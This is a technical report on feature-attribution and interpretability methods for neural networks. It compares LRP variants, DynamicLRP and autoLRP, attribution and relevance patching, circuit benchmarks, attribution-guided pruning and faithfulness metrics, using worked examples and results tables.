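Splitting products in half has a defect when there are three or more factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example y = x1·x2·x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives y = 24.

A program can compute this as (x1·x2)·x3. The relevance of 24 then splits into 12 for the product x1·x2 and 12 for x3, and the first 12 splits into 6 for x1 and 6 for x2. Computing x1·(x2·x3) instead gives 12 to x1 and 6 each to x2 and x3.

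| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each factor, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half to each factor, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Shapley values and integrated gradients, zero reference | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance because it gives different scores to two programs that have the same outputs and gradients for every input. Leave-one-out scores are the same for both programs, since setting any input to zero removes the whole output. But those scores sum to 72, three times the output, which makes them an odd standard for a method whose scores are supposed to sum to 24. An equal split of 8 each is a better comparison, and neither order of halving produces it.

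Ordinary attention doesn't offer this choice, as a defender of AttnLRP could point out, because the softmax comes between the two products and fixes their order. You et al. concede that the softmax prevents a direct test. But some models use linear attention, which omits the softmax, so a programmer can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). The second order is popular because it takes less computation for long texts.

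You et al. trained small networks of this kind to recognise handwritten digits in 14-by-14-pixel images. The two versions had the same weights, reached about 85% accuracy and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 1 for both leave-one-out scores and integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients passed this test but still did not agree with leave-one-out. Their correlation was −0.37, while AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. The signs of these correlations should be read with caution because You and colleagues divided each set of scores by its sum before comparing them, and dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every score.

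### Does it help to skip the softmax?

The same researchers then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, using two sets of film reviews, SST (short passages) and IMDB (full reviews). Their main measure was the correlation with leave-one-out scores, computed by masking one token at a time. They also removed tokens in order of score and measured how much better the output was preserved when they started with the lowest-scoring tokens than when they started with the highest-scoring ones.

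| Method | SST, agreement with leave-one-out | SST, removal test | IMDB, agreement with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.

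On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did, and You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. Their first explanation is that softmax produces even, nonzero weights by default when the scores carry no information, which makes LRP spread relevance over tokens. The printed rule doesn't support this when the scores are exactly 0, because it multiplies by the score and so returns 0. Their second explanation is more convincing: a Taylor expansion describes small changes near the actual scores, but removing a token is a large change. When several scores are large and similar, the local slopes are a poor guide to the effect of that change.

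To locate the error, they switched off the softmax rule in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, switching it off in the last six layers raised the agreement to 0.55, slightly higher than switching it off in every layer. But on IMDB, switching it off in only the last two layers lowered the agreement from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best results, around 0.30, came from switching it off in roughly the first seven to nine layers. The evidence against using the softmax rule in late layers therefore comes mostly from SST.

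The removal test is the best defense of AttnLRP. AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST, where CP-LRP had agreed much better with leave-one-out. CP-LRP did better on IMDB, where the two had agreed with leave-one-out about equally. Leave-one-out did worse than both LRP methods on both datasets, and its result on IMDB was less than half of theirs. This is unsurprising because leave-one-out underrates redundant features, and a long review often repeats the same point. A method can therefore agree poorly with leave-one-out and still be a better guide than leave-one-out to the effect of removing many tokens.

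You et al. acknowledge most of this. They note that masked text may be unfamiliar to the model, that their study covers only BERT and a toy network, and that they do not propose a better rule. Achtibat et al. tested AttnLRP on larger models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and found it more faithful than the alternatives they tried. The choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP also depends on the question. CP-LRP has performed better at ranking the words of a short text by the effect of deleting each one. However, it cannot explain why a model attended to one token instead of another, because it assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

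No agreed theory settles the matter. In *Playing the network backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) note that backward methods lack a common framework for comparing their calculations. They propose one that treats attribution as a game between two players on the network's graph, in which gradients and the alpha-beta rules correspond to different equilibria. Two of AttnLRP's creators contributed to the paper.

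### From whole layers to single operations

Someone also has to build the chosen rules into each model, which can take a lot of work. Achtibat and colleagues released a library for AttnLRP called LXT. According to its documentation, users have to replace every operation whose gradient differs from its relevance rule. This includes even the addition in a skip connection, so the line that adds the two tensors (the arrays of numbers that networks process) has to call an LXT function instead. For the demonstration models, the developers edited the source code of the Hugging Face library. Lee and Millan Arias count six supported groups of models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT.

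DynamicLRP avoids this by defining its rules for operations in the computation graph instead of for layers. It has rules for 47 operations, including matrix products, convolutions, softmax and layer normalisation, and needs no information about how the developer defined or connected the layers.

The traversal starts at the output. For each operation, DynamicLRP counts how many later operations used its result, and lowers the count whenever a share of relevance arrives from one of them. When the count reaches zero, all the shares have arrived and DynamicLRP can divide the operation's relevance among its inputs.

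This order is not enough, because the graph lacks some of the numbers that the rules need. PyTorch keeps only what the gradients require. For an addition c = a + b, the gradient is 1 for both inputs whatever their values, so PyTorch discards a and b to save memory. DynamicLRP's rule for addition needs them:

Rₐ = R_c · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

R_b = R_c · |b| / (|a| + |b|)

### One addition, step by step

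DynamicLRP solves this with what Lee and Millan Arias call a Promise, a placeholder that postpones the division until the missing numbers are found elsewhere in the graph. Suppose a developer has written the last step of the example network as an addition of a = 2·h1 and b = −1·h2, with a reshape between the first multiplication and the addition. With both hidden units at 3, a is 6, b is −3 and the output is 3.

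1. The traversal reaches the addition with a relevance of 3. The values of a and b are missing, so DynamicLRP creates a Promise with one branch for each.
2. The first branch arrives at the reshape, which has stored no values either. The branch records how to redo the reshape and how to send relevance back through it, then moves on.
3. The branch reaches the multiplication that produced a. A multiplication stores its factors because their gradients depend on each other, so DynamicLRP can calculate 2·3 = 6. It repeats the reshape on this number and has recovered a.
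4. The second branch finds the factors −1 and 3 and recovers b = −3.
5. With both numbers available, DynamicLRP splits the relevance of 3 by absolute size, into 2 for a and 1 for b.
6. The 2 goes back through the recorded reshape to the first multiplication, the 1 goes to the second, and the normal traversal resumes.

Such a search always succeeds if the user has set PyTorch to track gradients for the inputs, because every route through the graph ends at an input or a trained weight, and PyTorch stores those. If a branch reaches another addition whose result is also missing, that addition opens its own Promise, and DynamicLRP resolves the innermost Promise first. The other operations that can require Promises are sum, mean, concatenate, stack and unstack. DynamicLRP saves the routes it finds, so it can explain another input to the same model without searching again.

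The recovered numbers are exact, but the rule that uses them is questionable because it splits relevance by absolute size, as DLBacktrace's default mode does. As a result, b gets positive relevance even though it lowered the output. For matrix products, DynamicLRP uses the epsilon or gamma rule, both of which account for signs. If the developer had written the last layer of the example network as a matrix product, the epsilon rule would have given h1 and h2 relevances of 6 and −3.

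Under the absolute-value rule, the order of additions also affects the relevances. In the sum 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, adding the first two numbers first gives relevances of 2, 1 and 1. Adding the last two first gives 3, 0.75 and 0.25. Splitting by signed contributions would give 6, −3 and 1 in either order. You et al. found this kind of order dependence in products. The absolute-value rule also causes it in addition, which transformers use at every skip connection.

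### Deadlock

Skip connections can also stop the search. Suppose operation E produces a value that reaches an addition by two routes, one through C and then B, and the other only through D, which stores nothing. Going backward from the addition, the Promise's first branch finds the value it needs at B. B cannot pass on relevance yet, because the addition has not divided any.

The second branch goes through D and needs the value stored at E. In the normal order, E must wait for relevance from both routes. But the relevance from C depends on B, B depends on the Promise, and the Promise depends on the value stored at E, so none of them can proceed.

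DynamicLRP resolves this circular dependency by separating the retrieval of values from the delivery of relevance. It creates a Pre-Promise, which can read E's stored value early but cannot send relevance into E. The value travels back to the addition and completes the Promise. The addition then divides its relevance, and B and C pass on their shares. Once E has a share from each route, it adds them up and passes on the total as usual. No operation passes on relevance twice, which would double-count part of the output.

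### What the search costs

Let n be the number of operations in the graph and m the number of connections between them. Let C_f and C_b be the costs of the most expensive forward step and the most expensive relevance step. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time is at most of the order

(C_f + C_b) · (n + m)

The proof depends on two branches never searching through the same intermediate operation. DynamicLRP merges branches when they meet, so all the searches together redo at most n forward steps. In RoBERTa-large, a language model with 1,465 operations in its graph, 243 Promises required 438 search steps.

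The extra memory is at most on the order of the number of Promises times the size of the largest stored activation. This guarantee is looser than the one for time, because a large transformer has hundreds of Promises and its activations grow with the length of the text. Lee and Millan Arias call the overhead "provably minimal", but they prove that the time grows no faster than it does for an ordinary backward pass, so the method could still be slower by a considerable constant factor.

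Adding modules to a model does not necessarily add many Promises. Flan-T5-large has 5,713 operations and 798 Promises. Attaching adapters, small trainable modules used for fine-tuning, almost doubles the number of operations to 10,897 but raises the number of Promises only to 847.

### Coverage and faithfulness

Lee and Millan Arias counted how many operations their rules cover in 15 models for images, text and speech. They report 31,464 of 31,465, though their figures for the individual models add up to 30,865. Either way, the rules miss only one operation. It rescales trained weights in the speech model Wav2Vec2, so relevance can reach the input without it. The 15 models include Mamba, a state-space model that processes text without attention, which shows that the approach carries over to quite different designs.

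Coverage means that a rule exists for an operation, which is little evidence that the rule is good. The 15 models also include no mixture-of-experts model, and the 47 operations do not include top-k selection, which such models usually need to choose experts for each token.

The faithfulness results are mixed. The table gives the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant features first and one from removing the most relevant first, so a larger area is better. The specialised method is AttnLRP for the transformers and standard LRP from the Zennit package for VGG16, which has no attention.

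| Model and data | Integrated gradients | Specialised LRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNette pictures | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IMDb reviews | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia text | 1.68 | 3.16 | 2.59 |

DynamicLRP has a small lead on VGG16, which comes entirely from identifying unimportant pixels. Removing the most relevant pixels first damaged the prediction slightly more with Zennit's ranking than with DynamicLRP's (2.72 against 2.65). DynamicLRP ties with AttnLRP on the vision transformer, but AttnLRP was clearly better on both datasets with Llama. Lee and Millan Arias suggest that DynamicLRP spreads relevance over equally influential tokens while AttnLRP produces sharper peaks, which score better on ranking-based tests. That may be so, but the two Llama results contradict their claim that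 DynamicLRP "matches or surpasses specialised implementations".

They also tested three models that answer a question by marking a passage in a text, checking whether the highest-scoring token outside the question fell within the correct answer. On BERT, it did in 58% of cases with DynamicLRP and 52% with AttnLRP. DynamicLRP reached 94% on RoBERTa-large and 95% on Flan-T5-large, two models that the AttnLRP software does not support. Integrated gradients reached 35% and 80%.

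This is weaker evidence than the removal tests. We would expect relevance to land on the answer's own words, and a method that always highlighted them would score well without showing which other words led the model to that answer. Lee and Millan Arias note that the measure also depends on how often the model is right, so they report a second measure, which uses the answer the model chose. On BERT, DynamicLRP's top token fell within the chosen answer 99% of the time, and AttnLRP's did 81% of the time.

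The Llama tests used the gamma rule with γ = 1, while the question-answering tests used γ = 0.001, which is practically the basic rule. DynamicLRP runs on a new architecture without new code, but users still have to choose the rules' parameters, and a good value for one model may not suit another.

### autoLRP and DLBacktrace's second engine

autoLRP, a PyTorch package from 2026, also works on single operations but has no need of Promises. The user wraps the model's input before running it, and autoLRP replaces a handful of operations with versions that save their activations during the forward pass. This is simpler than searching for the numbers afterwards. On the other hand, the user has to prepare for an explanation before the model runs, and the saved activations take up memory.

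autoLRP comes with presets for AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so a user can compare the two on the same model by changing one setting. CP-LRP is difficult for any system that looks at operations one by one, because it treats the two factors of AV differently, while in the graph AV is a matrix product like any other. autoLRP therefore examines the graph first and labels the factor that came out of a softmax. It also expands fused attention, which PyTorch runs as a single operation, into its ordinary steps. If an operation has no rule, autoLRP stops with an error, which is safer than returning a heatmap from an incomplete calculation. Its documentation has examples for VGG16, a vision transformer, GPT-2 and BERT, but no faithfulness results to compare with DynamicLRP's.

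DLBacktrace's general engine builds its graph from the model and a sample input. Only the separate engine that Sankarapu and colleagues supply for mixture-of-experts models requires the user to name the model family (GPT-OSS, JetMoE, OLMoE or Qwen). That engine needs new code to support any other family. DynamicLRP and autoLRP are designed to remove this dependence on family-specific code.

The separate engine has the advantage of reporting how much relevance each expert received in every layer. A trace through single operations would also pass through the experts, but it would label them only as matrix products, so the user would have to work out which product belonged to which expert.

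## Scoring internal units

Relevance passes through every internal unit on its way from the output to the inputs, so a backward trace already computes scores for neurons, attention heads and experts. The user only has to store these scores. For a unit that consists of many values, such as an attention head, the score is the sum of the values' relevances.

LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* demonstrates this on a small Llama model. The library stores relevance where PyTorch normally keeps gradients, so standard PyTorch code can record it at any layer. The prompt mentions cats and dogs and ends with "My cats love to play with my", which the model continues with "dogs". In the early layers, relevance falls on both animal words and on the start-of-text token. In the late layers, almost all of it is on the last token, where the model forms its prediction. The demonstration divides each layer's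 relevances by the largest one in that layer, so the plotted values can be compared within a layer but not between layers.

### Checking a score by switching the unit off

In the example network, the basic rule gives h1 a score of +6 and h2 a score of −3. Anyone with full access can check these scores by overwriting a unit's activation and running the rest of the network. Setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 6, from 3 to −3, and setting h2 to zero raises it by 3, from 3 to 6, so both changes match the scores. The match is exact because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so neither unit's contribution depends on the other.

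One more nonlinear step is enough to break this agreement. Suppose the network ends with another ReLU:

z = ReLU(2·h1 − h2)

The output is still 3 and the new ReLU is on, so the scores remain 6 and −3. But setting h1 to zero now makes the sum −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output drops by only 3, half of h1's score. In a deep network, many such steps lie between a unit and the output. The trace uses their state at the actual input, but changing the unit can change that state.

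### Attribution patching and conductance

Zero may be a value that a unit never takes in practice. Researchers therefore often replace its activation with the one from a second input, such as the same sentence with a different name. This intervention is called activation patching. If h is the original activation and h′ the replacement, the effect is

effect(h) = f(x) − f(x with h set to h′)

Activation patching takes a forward pass for every unit, which is too many for a large model. Attribution patching replaces the intervention with a first-order approximation:

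effect(h) ≈ (h − h′) · ∂f/∂h

The gradient here is taken at the original input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every unit. As *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the output is sensitive to that difference. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of every score.

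Conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden units. It follows the same path in m steps, multiplies each change in the unit by the gradient at that step, and adds up the products:

conductance(h) = Σₖ (hₖ − hₖ₋₁) · ∂f/∂hₖ,  k = 1, …, m

Conductance, like integrated gradients, handles saturation, but attribution patching does not. Much software approximates conductance by averaging the gradients first and then multiplying by the unit's total change. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call this technically incorrect but find that it agrees closely with the exact calculation in practice.

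Conductance moves all the units together, so it may not predict what happens when only one of them changes. A more direct approach is to move a single unit from h′ to h, hold the others on its layer fixed, and average the gradients along the way. With enough steps, this gives the exact effect, but every unit needs its own path. The table compares the methods on the network with the extra ReLU, using zeros as the replacement.

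| Method | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of setting the unit to zero | 3 | −3 |
| Basic relevance rule | 6 | −3 |
| Attribution patching | 6 | −3 |
| Conductance | 6 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients along the unit's own path | 3 | −3 |

### Where the approximation fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the part of the network after the patched unit. If patching changes the activation by δ, the leading term of the error is

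½ · δᵀHδ

where H holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. These depend on everything downstream. In three families of models, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron's own function is therefore useless, and in their tests it was worse than none.

The right correction takes one extra backward pass per unit. Zhang and Wang tested it on the attention heads of several language models. They measured the error on the five heads with the largest actual effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. One task was indirect object identification, where a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Applying the correction in five steps cut the error on this task from 18% to 3% for GPT-2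 and from 20% to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It helped much less with factual recall, where Llama's error fell from 53% to 49%.

Errors of this size can hide an important unit. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest actual effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and treating a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. For this head the ratio was 1.32. In a test on Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

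A single correction can also increase the error if patching changes the activation a lot. On the name task with Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps reduced it to 18%. In the network with the extra ReLU, a single correction would have no effect, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the bend.

### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take a different approach and keep the single backward pass. Relevance patching replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

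effect(h) ≈ (h − h′) · ρ(h)

LRP multiplies an activation by the coefficient to get its relevance. In the example network, the coefficient equals the gradient, so RelP gives the same scores as attribution patching and has the same error when the extra ReLU is added. The methods differ in transformers, where RelP treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input.

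Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 prompts from the name task. The table shows each method's correlation with the measured effects for four of their eight models, listing attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running total that skip connections carry through the network.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
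|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The two changes just described are the only ones that Jafari and colleagues made for the GPT-2 models, yet they raised the correlation for GPT-2 large's feed-forward outputs from 0.01 to 0.96. Correlations for attention outputs improved less in most models, and in GPT-2 small they fell slightly. RelP's correlations were also much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the results for small models may not carry over to large ones.

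*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP scores as a "hypothesis generator" for neurons that may matter causally. Any of these approximations can sensibly be used this way, by scoring every unit with little compute and then patching the highest-scoring ones.

### From single units to circuits

Even exact effects of single units don't reveal which group of units is sufficient for a task. In the network with the extra ReLU, setting h1 and h2 to zero separately gives drops of 3 and −3, which sum to 0, but setting both to zero together gives a drop of 3.

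The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests components or connections in groups. It keeps the highest-scoring ones, known as a circuit, replaces the activations of all the others with those from a second input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. It repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. One of its two summary measures is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best.

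On the name task with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, random scores for connections got 0.72 and attribution patching got 0.15, where lower is better. Adding integrated gradients improved this to 0.02. Exact patching of each connection did worse than both approximations, at 0.49, although it matched them on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

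Arora, Acharya and colleagues later ran more methods on whole components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They used the benchmark's other measure, which rewards circuits that preserve or strengthen the correct preference. Subtracting the result for a random order from each method's average over twelve pairs of model and task gives these gains:

| Method | Gain over a random order |
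|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.19 |
| RelP | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.55 |
| RelP without the attention rule | 0.58 |
| Exact patching, better of two versions | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.02 |
| AttnLRP | 1.05 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.79 |

RelP does better than attribution patching here, but much worse than AttnLRP. The version in the second row holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. Jafari and colleagues did not use that rule in their own experiments, and the fourth row is closer to what they tested. These results conflict with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which states that RelP performs best on the benchmark.

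Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by training. It repeatedly chooses a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answers. It leads the benchmark's public leaderboard for connections, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But it produces one ranking for a whole task, so it can't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

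### Removing neurons by score

Scores for internal units can also guide pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing the parts that matter least. Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025) compared three methods for this in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*. They work for the company that developed one of the methods, DLBacktrace.

They trained VGG19, ResNet50 and a vision transformer on four sets of medical images, including bone X-rays, endoscopy pictures and fetal ultrasound scans. For each model, they scored the neurons on ten images per class, averaged the scores and set the weights of the lowest-scoring neurons to zero. They chose the ten images in three ways: at random, by the model's confidence, and from clusters of similar images. The table gives the range of the mean accuracy drop across these three methods, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

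| Method | 15% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | −0.001 to 0.000 | 0.016 to 0.027 | 0.196 to 0.205 | 0.382 to 0.397 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 to 0.002 | 0.026 to 0.039 | 0.224 to 0.255 | 0.375 to 0.398 |
| DLBacktrace | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.054 to 0.059 | 0.215 to 0.239 | 0.384 to 0.400 |

LRP lost the least accuracy at 30% and 50% pruning. Malik and colleagues rank DLBacktrace second and integrated gradients third, but their own figures put integrated gradients ahead of DLBacktrace at 30%. Results varied widely across datasets and architectures, with standard deviations at 30% of 0.04 for LRP, 0.04 to 0.07 for integrated gradients and 0.11 to 0.12 for DLBacktrace. Much of this variation reflects differences between the models, since the vision transformers tolerated far more pruning than the ResNets. Comparing the methods on each model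 separately would show whether LRP's lead is consistent.

Malik and colleagues also did not report a baseline, such as removing neurons at random or removing those with the smallest weights, which is the usual low-compute method. At 15% pruning, where almost nothing changes, any method might do equally well. The study therefore gives some evidence that LRP works better than DLBacktrace at moderate pruning rates, but no evidence that attribution is worth the effort for pruning.

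### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers score learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

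It is unclear how much scoring features instead of neurons helps. In Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for nearly all of the same ability in Llama 3.1 8B. They used RelP and read the activations inside each feed-forward block instead of at its output. On the benchmark's separate test of locating concepts, Mueller and colleagues found features no better than neurons.

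Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores for such features predict what the features do. They used GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. They computed the scores for a probe, a small classifier trained to tell positive from negative reviews by their features. To measure the features' actual effects, they increased a feature's activation while the model ran (steering) and recorded how this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

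Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP score correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant). The results for size are fragile, because when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

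This is weak evidence against SHAP itself. The scores explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail. For the linear probe, the failure on direction also has a simpler cause. A feature's SHAP value for one sentence is its weight in the probe times the difference between its activation and its average activation over 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 sentences from the same collection, so positive and negative differences nearly cancelled and the sign of the average was largely chance. The probe's plain weights, which keep their signs, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect.

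For the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The scores were also better at detecting additions than removals. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with an emotional word to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that changed from the rest with an accuracy measure of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted such a word, the measure was only 0.52.

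## Testing faithfulness by removing inputs

A removal test checks whether the scores of input features match their effects, much as overwriting a hidden unit's activation does for that unit. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly when the test removes the highest-scoring features first, and stay high when it starts with the lowest-scoring ones.

### Running a removal test

1. Fix the output to follow. For a classifier, this is the logit or probability of the class that the model predicts for the original input, even if the altered inputs change the prediction.
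2. Choose what replaces a removed feature, such as an average colour or a mask token.
3. Choose the step size, which is the number of features to remove before each query.
4. Remove features from the highest score to the lowest and record the output after each step.
5. Start again from the original input and remove features from the lowest score to the highest.
6. Plot both removal curves against the fraction of features removed, and subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A larger difference is better.

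In the example network, the main methods all score x1 above x2, so with zeros as the replacement they all produce the same two curves:

| Inputs removed | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One | −1 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Each step covers half of the horizontal axis. The area under a straight segment is its width times the average of its two ends, so the areas are

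½·(3 − 1)/2 + ½·(−1 + 0)/2 = 0.25

½·(3 + 6)/2 + ½·(6 + 0)/2 = 3.75

The difference is 3.5. Ranking x2 above x1 would give −3.5, so random rankings average 0.

Papers often call the first curve the deletion curve and pair it with an insertion curve, which starts with all features replaced and restores them in order from the highest score to the lowest. If the replacement is the same, insertion passes through the same inputs as removing the least relevant features first, but in reverse order, so the area is again 3.75.

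The test's settings need as much care as the attribution. Removing pixels one at a time from a 224-by-224 image takes about 50,000 queries per curve, so most tests remove them in groups. The value that replaces the removed pixels can also favour a method whose reference input matches it, as the earlier comparison of references showed. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour to avoid matching the usual black reference of integrated gradients. The user also has to decide whether to sort inputs by signed score or by absolute value. An input that scores −3 comes after one that scores 1 in signed order but before it by absolute value.

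An attribution method can directly optimise its score on a removal test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion area minus the deletion area, and evaluates the results with two different replacements for the removed inputs. An attribution tuned to a removal test should do well on that test, so its result with a replacement it was not tuned for is more informative.

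### What a ranking leaves out

Removal curves depend only on the order of the scores, so the leave-one-out scores (4, −3), the Shapley values (5, −2) and the integrated gradients (6, −3) all get 3.5. The pair (10, 3) also gets 3.5, even though it sums to 13 when the output is 3 and gives x2 a positive score when x2 lowers the output. Anyone who intends to interpret the size or sign of a score needs a test that takes them into account.

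Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the most common criteria in one notation. Two of them, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text, test a set R of features, usually the k with the highest scores:

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness means the output depends on R, and low sufficiency means R alone is enough to keep the output high. Each is the drop in output at one point of a removal curve, so they also don't depend on the size of the scores once R is fixed. DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over several sizes of R, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens.

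If R contains only x1, comprehensiveness is 3 − (−1) = 4 and sufficiency is 3 − 6 = −3. By convention, a sufficiency of −3 is better than 0, although 0 would mean that x1 alone reproduces the output exactly.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, compares the scores with actual changes in the output. It removes random sets S of a fixed size and correlates two quantities:

corr( Σ aᵢ over i in S,  f(x) − f(x without S) )

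*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses 100 random sets per picture, each containing 7,526 of the picture's 150,528 colour values, or about 5%. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either, because all the sets are the same size. For example, adding 4 would turn the Shapley values 5 and −2 into 9 and 2, which reverses the sign of x2's score but leaves the correlation the same.

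Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, uses the size of the scores as well. It applies random changes I to the input and averages the squared error of the prediction:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ aᵢ·Iᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

Here, aᵢ is an effect per unit of change. Most scores in this report already represent the full effect of removing a feature, so the sum of the removed features' scores can replace Σ aᵢ·Iᵢ.

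Three removals are possible in the example network: x1, x2 and both. They reduce the output by 4, −3 and 3, respectively. The Shapley values predict reductions of 5, −2 and 3, so the squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67.

| Attribution | Scores for x1 and x2 | Area difference | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 and −3 | 3.5 | 1.33 |
| Shapley values | 5 and −2 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
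| Integrated gradients | 6 and −3 | 3.5 | 1.33 |
| DLBacktrace, default mode | 2.27 and 0.73 | 3.5 | 5.65 |
| Arbitrary scores | 10 and 3 | 3.5 | 57.3 |

The squared-error test detects the arbitrary scores, but which methods it ranks highest depends on the removals it includes. If it removes only one input at a time, leave-one-out scores have an error of 0 by definition, Shapley values have 1 and integrated gradients has 2. With all three removals, the lowest possible error is 0.44, which the LIME scores of 4.67 and −2.33 from the earlier comparison happen to reach. A low infidelity therefore shows that the scores fit a particular set of changes, and a publication should state which changes it used.

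### Different formulas under the same names

Software does not always follow these definitions. Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *xai_evals*, describe an evaluation package from the company behind DLBacktrace. Its "faithfulness" for tabular data is

(1/n) · Σ |f(x) − f(x with feature i changed)| · |aᵢ|

where higher is better. This formula favours large scores whether or not they are accurate. With zeros as the changed values, leave-one-out scores get 12.5 on the example network, Shapley values 13, integrated gradients 16.5 and the arbitrary pair (10, 3) wins with 24.5. DLBacktrace's default mode gets 5.6 if relevance starts at the output's value of 3, but 188 if it starts at 100. The package may rescale scores before it applies the formula, but the printed definition does not include that step.

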